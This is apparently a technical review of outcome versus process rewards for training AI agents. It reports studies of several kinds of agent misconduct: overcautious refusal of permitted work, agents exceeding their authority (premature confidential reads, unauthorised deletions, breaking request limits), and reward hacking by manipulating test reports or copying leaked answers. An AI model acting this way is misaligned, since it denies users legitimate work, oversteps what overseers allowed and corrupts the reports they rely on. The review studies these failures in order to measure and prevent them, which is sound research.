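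### The four arms

| Arm | Training reward | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Outcome reward | That the policy would have improved as much without the process reward |
| Process only | Process reward | That the process reward could replace the outcome reward |
| Both | Outcome reward + λ × process reward | (The arm under test) |
| Both, shuffled | Outcome reward + λ × the process reward of a random rollout from the same group | That any extra signal of the same size would have helped as much |

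In the shuffled arm, the developer randomly reassigns the process scores within each group. The group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, but a score no longer carries information about the rollout that receives it. For example, four rollouts might have outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and process scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. With separate normalisation and λ = 1, swapping the middle two scores raises the second rollout's advantage from +0.66 to +2.37 and lowers the third's from +0.37 to −1.34. Averaged over all shuffles, each rollout's process advantage is zero, so this arm trains on the outcome reward plus noise.

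If the developer adds the two rewards before normalising, the noise also weakens the outcome signal. In this example, it raises the typical standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.58, which reduces the outcome signal to 86% of its strength. The shuffled arm may therefore do worse than the outcome-only arm, so a process reward has to beat both, because beating only the shuffled arm is weak evidence that it helps.

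The process-only arm shows what the policy does without an outcome reward to restrain it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the condition under which every policy that is best for the process reward is also best for the outcome. In each situation, the actions that lead to the most process reward over the rest of the attempt must all lead to the best outcome. The condition fails if a worse action leads to the most process reward in even one situation, whether alone or tied with a better action. The agent that earns a point for each check fails the condition on its last turn, when another check earns more than submitting. But a process reward that fails alone may still be useful alongside an outcome reward.

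All arms should start from the same model and use the same tasks, number of updates, number of rollouts, and limits on turns and text. The limits matter because a process reward can make an agent work for longer, as it did in film editing. The scorer also takes computing time that the outcome-only arm could use for extra rollouts. The developer should put the same effort into tuning each arm, and decide how to choose the final version of each policy before seeing any test results.

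Each arm also needs several seeds, which are repeats of the same training run with different random numbers. The number of seeds depends on the smallest difference that would change the decision.

### Evidence as a process reward

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran three of the four arms in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*. Their main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions requiring facts from more than one Wikipedia article, such as whether two film directors had the same nationality. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 500 updates, with 20 questions per update and four rollouts per question. They verified outcomes by checking whether the model's answers to 7,405 other questions exactly matched the reference answers.

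| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.78 |
| Process only, gold evidence | 47.27 |
| Outcome only | 57.73 |
| Outcome + language-model judge | 58.28 |
| Outcome + proposed verifier | 60.18 |
| Outcome + gold evidence | 61.40 |

"Gold evidence" means the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. The process reward compares the agent's evidence with these sentences, while the proposed verifier uses fixed rules instead. For example, it checks that a passage the agent cites occurs in the source.

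Training on the gold-evidence reward alone raised accuracy only half a point above the untrained model's. Combining it with the outcome reward raised accuracy 3.67 points above training on outcomes alone. A developer who tested the gold-evidence reward only by itself would have discarded a useful signal, and one who tested only the combination might have overestimated what that reward could do alone.

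Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 7,405 questions, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points from question sampling alone. The language-model judge's gain of 0.55 points is smaller than that, while the proposed verifier's gain of 2.45 is about three times as large. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated because every run used the same seed.

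The results in other settings are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues also trained on code, visual problems and mathematics, used a 9-billion-parameter model, and repeated the HotpotQA comparison with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. In all nine pairs of runs, the policy trained with the verifier beat the one trained on outcomes alone, by 1.15 to 6.67 points. The largest gain came from a mathematics competition with few problems, so it is among the least certain.

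The process reward may have helped by producing extra updates, regardless of what its scores measured. If the policy answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, all four rollouts are correct 66% of the time, and in those groups only the process reward produces an update. Accuracy rose from the judge to the verifier to the gold evidence, even though all three can cause updates in such groups. This suggests that the content of the scores mattered, but the missing shuffled arm would have tested it directly.

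### A placebo for step credit

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, included a control of this kind. Their method starts from the automatic check that decides whether an agent has succeeded. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a purchase succeeds only if the product, its features, the selected options and the price all match the request. VICT separates these conditions, works out which of them decided the result, and searches the logs for the actions that met or broke them. It then adjusts the advantage of those actions:

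final advantage = outcome advantage + λ × (credit, limited to between −c and c)

With VICT, an agent that found a suitable product but chose the wrong size can receive credit for the search and a penalty for the purchase. If the logs don't connect any action with a condition, VICT makes no adjustment.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop and on ALFWorld, the household game. Each run had 300 updates and 38,400 rollouts. The table gives average success rates and standard deviations over three seeds.

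| Training | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| Credit through randomised links | 79.4 ± 3.9 | 67.3 ± 3.4 |
| Credit to final actions only | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 75.4 ± 1.8 |
| Direct reward for each condition | 88.6 ± 1.7 | 78.2 ± 1.5 |
| Full VICT | 93.7 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 0.9 |

The placebo, in the second row, credits the same number of actions as VICT but shuffles the links between actions and conditions within each group. VICT gained 16.1 and 17.5 points over outcome-only training, while the placebo gained 1.8 and 1.2, well within the variation between seeds. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on crediting the right actions.

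Directly rewarding each condition produced about two-thirds of VICT's gain, so a developer considering an elaborate process reward should add a simple one to the comparison as a fifth arm. VICT increased training time by 12% to 17% on these two tasks, and adapting it to a new kind of task took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. A slightly longer outcome-only run could close a two-point gap, but probably not a 16-point one.

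This experiment has no process-only arm. Its evaluation is also not independent of training, because the same automatic check supplied the outcome reward, the step credit and the final success rate. A fault in that check would affect all three. The risk is small in ALFWorld, where the simulator records whether a mug is in the cabinet. It would be much larger in programming, where a set of tests can miss important errors.

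### What outcome rewards already teach

Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO assigns credit in more detail than one value per rollout whenever rollouts begin with the same text, even though it appears to give every word in a rollout the same credit.

Suppose six rollouts earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The third has a positive advantage and the other two have negative ones. Because the opening is identical, all three advantages act on the same word probabilities, and their average is

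(0.333 − 0.417) / 0.376 = −0.22

where 0.333 is the average reward of the three rollouts, 0.417 is the average of all six, and 0.376 is the standard deviation. The update is the same as if a process scorer had given the opening a reward of 0.333. This is the value that a developer would get by sampling three continuations from that point and averaging their results.

The proof assumes that every token in a group has equal weight and that the algorithm makes only one update from each batch of rollouts. The hidden process reward has an effect only when rollouts in a group begin with the same text. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained rollouts with a shared opening, and the shared portion grew during training. However, that count includes groups in which only two rollouts share a few words. Sharing also ends at the first different word, so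 two agents that reach the same web page after wording their reasoning differently get no shared credit for what they do there.

If every rollout in a group fails, the hidden process reward also gives every step an advantage of zero. The argument therefore weakens the case for a separate process reward on tasks with mixed results, but not on tasks the policy almost never solves.

The analysis also shows a weakness in the usual baseline, ordinary GRPO. In the example, training makes the shared opening less likely even though the best rollout began with it, and this effect grows with the number of rollouts that share the opening. Sullivan and Koller corrected for this number and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model again. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, ordinary GRPO reduced average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 48.4%, while the corrected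 version raised it to 55.8%. Almost any process reward would look good next to a baseline that makes the model worse, so a comparison should always report the untrained model's score.

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes models that learned to assess other models' work while being rewarded only for the final verdict. The trained models also became better at finding the first faulty step in agents' attempts, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. The improvement was larger in mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking each line that leads to it.

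*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone can be enough, even for long tasks. It attributes the frequent failures of such training to having too few groups that contain both successes and failures, and to the policy moving too far from where it started. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on a pool of only 90 tasks, with a method that addresses both problems, reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The same principles also improved software repair.

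Sampling more rollouts per group makes mixed groups more common. At a success rate of 5%, the share of groups without any success falls from 66% with eight rollouts to 19% with 32 and 4% with 64. A process reward is another way to use the same compute budget. It is most attractive when each rollout takes a lot of compute or the success rate is so low that even 64 rollouts rarely include a success.

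A model's leaderboard position doesn't show whether a process reward would have improved that model further. The effect of a process reward may also depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites experiments in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards. A comparison on a small model can therefore mislead a developer who intends to train a large one.

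### Right answers reached by invalid steps

An outcome reward gives a sound solution and an unsound one the same score if they end in the same answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) examined solutions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote after outcome-only training. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for n = 1 and declared the problem solved. The researchers call this kind of jump to a correct answer a miracle step.

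The researchers suspect that the model often remembers the answer. When they made it reply without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had other kinds of flaws. If the model can recall an answer, it can earn the outcome reward without learning the derivation.

The team then trained the same starting model with a reward model's score in place of the outcome reward. The reward model compared each complete solution with a rubric for that problem and gave it between 0 and 10 points. The first two rows below refer to the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. The first row is derived from the published gaps between the two measures.

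| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with a correct answer and valid reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Solutions with errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The rubric reward worked without an outcome reward, but the gold-evidence reward for HotpotQA did not. This is probably because the rubrics cover strategy, calculation, logic and conclusion, so a solution can hardly score well without solving the problem. On HotpotQA, however, an agent can find all the right evidence and still give the wrong answer.

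Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples, and judged whether the final solutions were valid. A blind spot shared across these roles could therefore have inflated the second row. Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the new model. The first row is stronger evidence because it depends only on reference answers, and it also shows a large gain. But it measures whether the model finds the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, not how often it succeeds on a single attempt.

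The rubric-trained model also wrote longer solutions. The researchers argue that the extra length was not padding, because longer solutions were less likely to be valid (a correlation of −0.24). The correlation isn't conclusive, since hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. Comparing solutions to the same problem would be more informative.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how often outcome rewards give individual steps the wrong credit. In 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and training would have rewarded them. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and training would have discouraged them. These mistakes make learning slower and noisier, but many of them cancel out over a large number of attempts because sound steps lead to success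 more often than unsound ones. Miracle steps don't cancel out, because they do lead to the correct answer.

### Verdicts without enough evidence

The same problem arises when a model has to choose between two verdicts. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues at Singapore Management University trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. The model could use tools to examine the rest of the program. They compared a reward for the verdict alone with

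reward = 0.6 × correct verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × type of flaw

where the evidence score measures the overlap between the parts of the program that the model cites and those cited by a stronger model. A correct verdict by itself earns more than a wrong one can earn from evidence.

Each test pair contained a flawed piece of code and its repaired version. With the verdict-only reward, the model judged both versions correctly in 27.7% of pairs and called both flawed in 31.7%. With the combined reward, these figures were 37.8% and 19.0%. Most of the improvement came from the evidence score, since adding only the type of flaw to the verdict-only reward had raised the share of pairs judged correctly to 28.9%.

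The verdict-only policy made an average of 5.6 tool calls per attempt, more than the 4.3 made by the policy with the combined reward, so the researchers go too far when they describe it as guessing without evidence. It apparently investigated but made poorer use of what it found. The evidence reward improved the verdicts without making the investigations longer, which is a good sign in a process reward. The size of the benefit remains uncertain because the study's significance tests compare the final model with other systems, not with the verdict-only version.

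### Outcome checks that pass wrong work

Training on outcomes alone is only as trustworthy as the check on the outcome. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined the tests that decide whether a model has repaired a program. Of 873 repairs that passed their tests in a set of training data, 19.4% behaved differently from the true repair in a case that the problem report described. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites the same audit as finding that between 25% and 28.5% of tasks in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution.

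These errors are systematic because a gap in a task's tests rewards the same wrong solution every time the policy produces it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half of the training checks too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points. It also cites evidence that checks can fail successful attempts. In a sample of 150 failing verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks, 15.3% were wrong.

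A correct check can still give a misleading score if the agent has influenced what the check measures or obtained the answer by a forbidden method. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at the same task that both received full marks. One agent worked out the result from the data provided, and the other copied leaked answers. Comparing their results with the reference answer couldn't reveal this difference.

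The team therefore examined the whole path from what the agent can see and change to the final reward. They selected 456 attempts from more than 31,000 public ones, and human reviewers found reward hacking in 69% of the selected attempts. The sample includes attempts in which researchers had deliberately elicited reward hacking, so the 69% is not an estimate of how common it is. Records from the system that ran the agents made it possible to identify reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcripts.

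Training on outcomes alone can also lead to reward hacking, so the policy with the highest outcome reward may not be the best one. If the developer compares policies on the reward that one of them was trained on, that policy has an unfair advantage.

### Choosing an outcome to judge by

No check is perfect, but a comparison can tolerate errors that affect every arm equally. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of correct work that the check passes, and f the share of wrong work that it passes. Then

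measured success = s × t + (1 − s) × f

Suppose two policies both truly succeed on 60% of tasks, and the check passes all correct work. If it also passes 5% of the first policy's failures and 20% of the second's, their measured success rates are 62% and 68%. The six-point difference exists only because the check passes more of the second policy's failures. Training can easily cause this, since each arm's reward can be exploited in different ways.

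The developer should therefore estimate t and f separately for each arm, using the final policy's own attempts. One way is to take a random sample of passes and failures from every arm and give them to reviewers who don't know which arm produced them. The true success rate is then

s = (measured success − f) / (t − f)

For the second policy, this gives (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60. If the difference between the arms disappears after this correction, it was not a real improvement.

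A verified outcome has to be independent of the process scorer, so reference answers, records of the final state or human reviewers are safer than another model from the same family. The agent must also be unable to read the check's answers or change the records the check uses. For code, a second set of tests not used in training can reveal solutions that pass only the first set. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* applies this idea before training by looking for solutions to short Python problems that pass the ordinary tests but fail a stricter version.

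New tests also need checking. In the audit of code repairs, 61.9% of the additional tests that language models wrote failed the correct repair. A test is useful only if it passes a known correct solution and fails the wrong one it is meant to catch, and a developer can confirm both by running it.

The outcome measure has to cover everything the developer wants from the result. Matching the reference answer is enough if the goal is a correct number. But if people will rely on the derivation, a solution that reaches the right answer through an unjustified step should count as a failure in every arm of the comparison.

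## Checking that the agent stayed within its authority

An accounting agent receives a request to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company rules forbid opening a recipient's confidential bank record before the recipient passes verification. The agent looks up the rules and opens the bank record at the same time, discovers that verification failed, and refuses to pay. The refusal is correct, so a check on the outcome finds no fault. Each step collected relevant information, so a process scorer that rewards investigation would probably give full marks. But the agent had no permission to read the bank record, and it can't undo having read it.

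### Premature reads and needless refusals

The invoice case comes from *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of agents that work inside company software. It has 100 pairs of simulated companies. In nearly every pair, the request and the tools are identical, but a record somewhere in the system shows that the request is permitted in one company and forbidden in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the permitted work and does nothing forbidden in either company, so an agent that always refuses or always complies will fail.

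GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, the best two of 11 model configurations, each passed about 60% of the pairs, but their weaknesses are nearly opposite. The table's two violation columns cover the companies where the request was forbidden, and the last two columns cover those where it was permitted.

| Model | Pairs passed | Only read something forbidden | Took a forbidden action | Completed permitted work | Refused permitted work |
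|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 54.3% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% | 32.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon never took a forbidden action, but it often opened protected records too early. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely opened them too early, but it refused almost a third of legitimate work. Astra did better on the 42 tasks that restrict reading, passing 72.2% to Neon's 10.3%. Neon did better on the other 58, passing 94.8% to Astra's 50.9%. Zhao and Lin chose this mix of tasks partly by trying the tasks on models, so the rates describe performance on this test, not in everyday office work.

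Of the 1,115 violations, 78.3% were premature reads and 12.4% were actions that agents took before they had enough evidence. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by agents that had seen the deciding facts. This is a problem for process rewards because step scorers often reward information gathering, which is when most of the violations happened.

In a separate experiment, a checklist of about 60 words greatly reduced the problem. It listed the rules and conditions to check but not the answers. On 12 tasks with restricted reading, four models had success rates between 30.6% and 86.1% without the checklist and at least 97.2% with it. The experiment was small, and only the largest of the four gains stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The checklist's writer also has to know beforehand which conditions apply, and Zhao and Lin did not test whether a general reminder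 would work as well.

### Completed tasks and exceeded permissions

Agents often exceed their authority in tasks they complete. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some without asking. For every task, the researchers listed what counted as completion and which actions the user had not authorised. Nothing blocked the unauthorised actions, but the agent could finish the task without them.

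Four models made 6,864 attempts and completed the task in 6,327 of them. In 1,209 of the completed attempts (19.1%), the agent took at least one unauthorised action from the list. The true rate may be higher, since the count leaves out unauthorised actions the researchers had not foreseen. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the rate across all attempts, which was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

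A check for harm would have missed many of these cases. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of attempts when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the type of work, but it doesn't prove that consulting the user was the cause.

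Completion rates did not predict overstepping in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but most of the models they tested completed about 95% of tasks, so their results could hardly show such an effect. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a clear relationship among 13 models. Models that completed at least 90% of tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of attempts, while the three weakest did so in less than 18%, probably because an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of attempts, but it completed only 26.9% of tasks.

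The rates of 43% to 61% are also unusually high because every task contained a tempting shortcut, and tasks generally stayed in the test only if an agent had taken one in trial runs. Overstepping was rarely necessary, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one model succeeded without it.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three older models' successes on a customer-service test. Between 27% and 78% of these successes, depending on the model and type of task, hid a breach of procedure. These figures include false statements to customers as well as forbidden actions, so the share in which a model exceeded its authority is smaller.

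### Why permission has to be checked over the whole history

*CreepScope* (2026) describes a permission by its tool, operation, resource, scope and time period. For example, an agent might be allowed to read one client's invoices in the accounting system until Friday. It would exceed this permission by changing an invoice, opening another client's invoices, or reading the invoices on Saturday. The paper also distinguishes between the authority someone has granted the agent, the authority its login details give it, the authority it uses, and the authority its current step needs.

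Checking that an agent stayed within its authority requires a complete log of its actions and of changes in its permissions. Actions that look acceptable separately can exceed a limit together. If a user allows ten paid requests to an outside service and the agent makes four from each of three accounts, each account is under the limit but the total is twelve. The order of events also matters. A request that was allowed in the morning may be forbidden in the afternoon if the user has since withdrawn permission to use the service and restored it only for public data. Similarly, if an agent publishes a result with outdated test evidence and then renews the evidence, the final state is correct, but the publication still broke the rules when it happened.

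In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and Jain (2026) constructed cases where every action passes its own check but the agent's runs together violate a rule about purpose, consent or delegation. Nine language models acting as judges approved almost all the actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw two runs side by side. A developer who uses a language model to check authority should therefore give it the full record, including other runs that handled the same data.

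### When exceeding authority earns more reward

Training can teach an agent to exceed its authority even if the reward measures real work accurately. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) showed this with tasks that meet two conditions. V is the reward for an attempt, measured from a fixed baseline.

- Compliant completion is possible: at least one attempt follows all the rules, reaches the basic goal and has V ≥ 0.
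- A violation pays more than any compliant strategy: max V over compliant attempts < max V over violating attempts.

Shen confirmed both conditions for every task by running a compliant solution and a profitable violation. A violation counts as profitable if its reward exceeds the most that any compliant attempt could earn, or a calculated upper limit on that amount.

In the main task, the agent has to complete a set of computing jobs using local resources or requests to an external API. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the environment doesn't enforce the limit. The reward depends on the value of the work completed. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, once on this reward alone and once with a penalty for any attempt that contained a violation. The table gives results on 24 test tasks, with two attempts at each under the strict limit and two under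 a larger allowance.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified work, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts with any violation, strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation, strict limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed without any violation, strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Verified work, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

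A developer who looked only at verified work under the strict limit would choose the policy trained on the task reward, which broke the limit in three-quarters of its attempts. A pass-or-fail check wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because all three policies reached the minimum goal every time. Developers need to count violations separately, so that extra work can't offset them.

With the penalty, none of the 48 attempts under the strict limit contained a profitable violation, though four broke the limit without earning more than a compliant attempt could. Zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A larger test on new tasks, with different limits and wordings, found one profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the policy trained on the task reward alone.

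The penalty didn't stop the agent from learning the job. Its verified work under the strict limit was barely above the untrained model's, but with the larger allowance it rose from 0.834 before training to 0.965 after, and the agent used the additional requests it was permitted. Testing the same task under two levels of permission therefore shows whether an agent has learned to respect a limit or has stopped using the service.

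Most real training data would contain fewer tasks that reward violations. Shen tried a mixture in which only 25% of the tasks did so, while the rest permitted the extra requests. After 128 updates, 97.9% of API attempts under the strict limit contained a profitable violation. In a shorter comparison, the figure for the same mixture had been only 18.8%, so an early check would have made the problem look much smaller. Verified work with the larger allowance ended at a perfect 1.000. The tasks that permitted extra requests probably didn't prevent the problem because they rewarded the same heavy use of the service.

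Checking the verified outcome exposes some violations. In another of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and was rewarded based on test reports it could manipulate. Training raised the reported score almost to its maximum, but actual repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even when the agent had the wider permission. In the API task, by contrast, the extra work was real, so only a check on authority could reveal the violations.

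The agent in Shen's study received one reward at the end of each attempt, not a process reward, so applying the result to process rewards is an inference. A scorer that credits useful-looking steps without checking permission also counts an unauthorised request as progress. The film-editing scorer, for example, gave +1 for new information relevant to the task. In an office, that rule would also reward an agent for reading a relevant file that it had no right to open. Step scores could make the habit easier to learn by rewarding each such read separately, but Shen did not test this. The evidence comes from one small model, and each comparison used one policy per kind of training.

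### How large a penalty has to be

Let V_c* be the highest reward that a compliant attempt can earn, and V_s* the highest that a violating attempt can earn. Shen subtracts λ from the reward of any attempt with at least one violation. (Here λ is the size of this penalty, not the process-reward weight.) The best compliant attempt still earns V_c*, while the best violating attempt now earns V_s* − λ. Compliance is the better strategy if

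V_c* > V_s* − λ

which means that

λ > V_s* − V_c*

If the best violation earns V_s* = 1.00 before any penalty and the best compliant strategy earns V_c* = 0.70, the penalty λ must exceed 0.30. At 0.20, the best violation still earns 0.80 and beats compliance, and at 0.30 the two strategies tie. Shen used a penalty of 1, which would reduce the best violation's reward to 0 in this example. If the check detected only half of all violations, the average penalty would be λ/2, so λ would have to exceed 0.60.

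Developers rarely know V_s*, because it depends on the most profitable violation the environment allows. This is a reason to set the penalty well above the estimated threshold, although penalties can also teach an agent to do as little as possible. Shen's penalty is also the same whether an attempt contains one violation or twenty, so violations after the first add no further penalty.

The threshold identifies the best strategy, but training may not find it. If every attempt in a GRPO group contains a violation, the penalty has no effect on the advantages. When 92% of attempts contain a violation, this happens in about half of all groups of eight.

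That may explain why a late penalty worked less well. Shen took a policy that had already learned to break the limit and continued its training with and without the penalty. Violations occurred in 34 of 48 API attempts with the penalty and 44 of 48 without it. The policy that had trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in 4 of 48 attempts on its own set of tasks. Including the authority check from the first update is therefore safer than adding it after violations appear.

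Learning about resource limits also affected how the policies behaved on unfamiliar tasks. In one, the agent had to process data and publish the result while the owner changed the rules about what evidence publication required. Every policy completed all the work, but the untrained model complied with the rules throughout in 67.2% of attempts, the policy trained on task reward in 53.1%, and the policy trained with the penalty in 89.1%. The benefit was smaller when the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside service and later granted it again on different terms. The policy trained with the penalty then complied in 56.3% of attempts, compared with 45.3% for the one trained on task reward.

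### Measuring excess authority

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) measures how much more authority an agent used than its task needed. This follows the security principle that a program should have only the access its current job requires, known as least privilege. The measure is used instead of a list of forbidden actions, which would miss whatever its writers did not foresee.

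Software rates each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading sensitive data, affecting many things at once, and making changes that persist. The rating for an attempt on each dimension is the highest rating of any of its actions. The researchers also decide in advance how much authority is sufficient for each task. Then, separately for each dimension,

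excess authority = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

For example, an agent that only has to read a bug report and suggest a repair needs no authority to change data. If it edits the program and the edit is rated 0.6, its excess authority on that dimension is 0.6. If the task required the same edit, the excess would be zero.

An action counts even if the environment blocks it, because a count of only completed actions would depend on the environment's permissions as well as the agent's choices. The software rates every action before it runs, based on the command, and again afterwards, based on its effects, and keeps the higher rating. If a permission system stops an agent from reading a password file, the agent does no damage, but it has still chosen to try and might do the same somewhere with weaker protection.

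The measure keeps only the highest rating, not a running total, so many small requests can together exceed a shared allowance without raising that rating. Limits such as the one in Shen's API task need a separate count.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks. The reward added 0.60 for success and 0.20 for sufficient evidence. Among other things, it subtracted 0.20 times a measure of excess authority and 0.75 times the severity of blocked actions. They compared the trained and untrained models on 2,896 attempts at 500 other tasks. Safe success, meaning success with enough evidence and no excess authority or forbidden change, rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Successful attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of all attempts.

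Most of this improvement came from greater competence. The trained model had 988 more safe successes but only 109 fewer successes with excess authority, so about 880 of the additional safe successes were tasks that the untrained model had not completed. The tasks were also easier than Shen's in one respect, because success was all or nothing and achievable within the agent's authority. Exceeding that authority therefore earned no extra task reward, and by the threshold formula even a small penalty is enough to deter this.

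The researchers chose the best of three training runs for these results. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6% safe success, while the other two reached 86.0% and 86.3%. The training did not carry over to an outside test in which agents choose between ordinary and more powerful tools. The untrained model chose an overly powerful tool in 45.2% of cases and the trained model in 45.0%. Training on a further 400 tasks, half of them in the style of that test, lowered the rate to 38.1%. The researchers set the reward weights by hand and did not test alternatives, so the experiment can't show how much each part of the reward contributed.

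### Training on the verdicts of a permission gate

Many agents already run behind a gate, a program that blocks tool calls that break a written policy. A banking agent's gate might block a payment unless the user has named the recipient or the account has paid them before. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used such a gate to choose training examples, accepting an attempt only if it succeeded and contained no call that the gate would deny. The agents worked under attack from instructions hidden in the text their tools returned.

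Before training, 37.2% of attempts by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, contained a call that the gate would have denied. Training on attempts the gate accepted lowered this to 28.8%. Training on all successful attempts, including those the gate rejected, lowered it to 30.8%, so the filter added little. Only 71 of the 570 successful training attempts contained a denied call, so the filter had little to remove.

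Yu then trained the model to prefer an accepted attempt to a rejected one. The choice of rejected attempts made a large difference.

| Rejected attempts in each pair | Attempts with a denied call after training |
|---|---|
| Failures without any denied call | 31.9% |
| Any failures (55% had a denied call) | 20.2% |
| Attempts with a denied call, cut off just after it | 10.3% |

Identifying the exact step where the agent made a denied call may also have helped. When Yu cut the rejected attempts at that call, 9.2% of attempts after training still contained a denied call, compared with 16.9% in a matching run that cut the same attempts at a random point. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference might be chance, but it is some evidence for feedback on individual steps, provided that the feedback concerns permission and not just apparent usefulness.

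Along with this improvement, success on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7% in the main run, a drop hidden by the overall average, which rose slightly from 35.5% to 39.9% across all test tasks. The agent had stopped creating calendar events, including ones the user had asked for, and completed none of the travel tasks that required a change. In a separate airline test, a similarly trained agent made no changes to any record in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, presumably because some requests call for no change. A violation rate is therefore of little use without the success rate on tasks that require the restricted action.

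The gate also made mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful attempts with a denied call, the gate had denied something the user had requested. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's attempts through the gate before training and looking for legitimate actions that it would block. Each denial includes the rule that triggered it, so a developer can find and correct the faulty rule before the agent learns to avoid permitted work.

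## Checking that safety did not fall

Supporters of process supervision argue that it is safer than training on outcomes. An outcome measure records only what its designers thought to measure, and corrupting the measurement may eventually be easier for a capable system than doing the work. If people judge each step by whether it makes sense, the system gains nothing by tampering with the final result. Engineers trusted the plan for unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope before anyone had seen it work in space, because they understood every part and stage. The same approach could work for tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts for the next 30 years.

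This argument holds only if a step's score doesn't depend on what happens afterwards and the scorer can recognise a harmful step. Many process rewards fail the first condition, because process reward models trained on sampled continuations learn from later success, and step-level GRPO adds later scores to each step's advantage. An agent can therefore still be rewarded for an early step whose only use is to make high scores easier to get later.

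### Training on one step at a time

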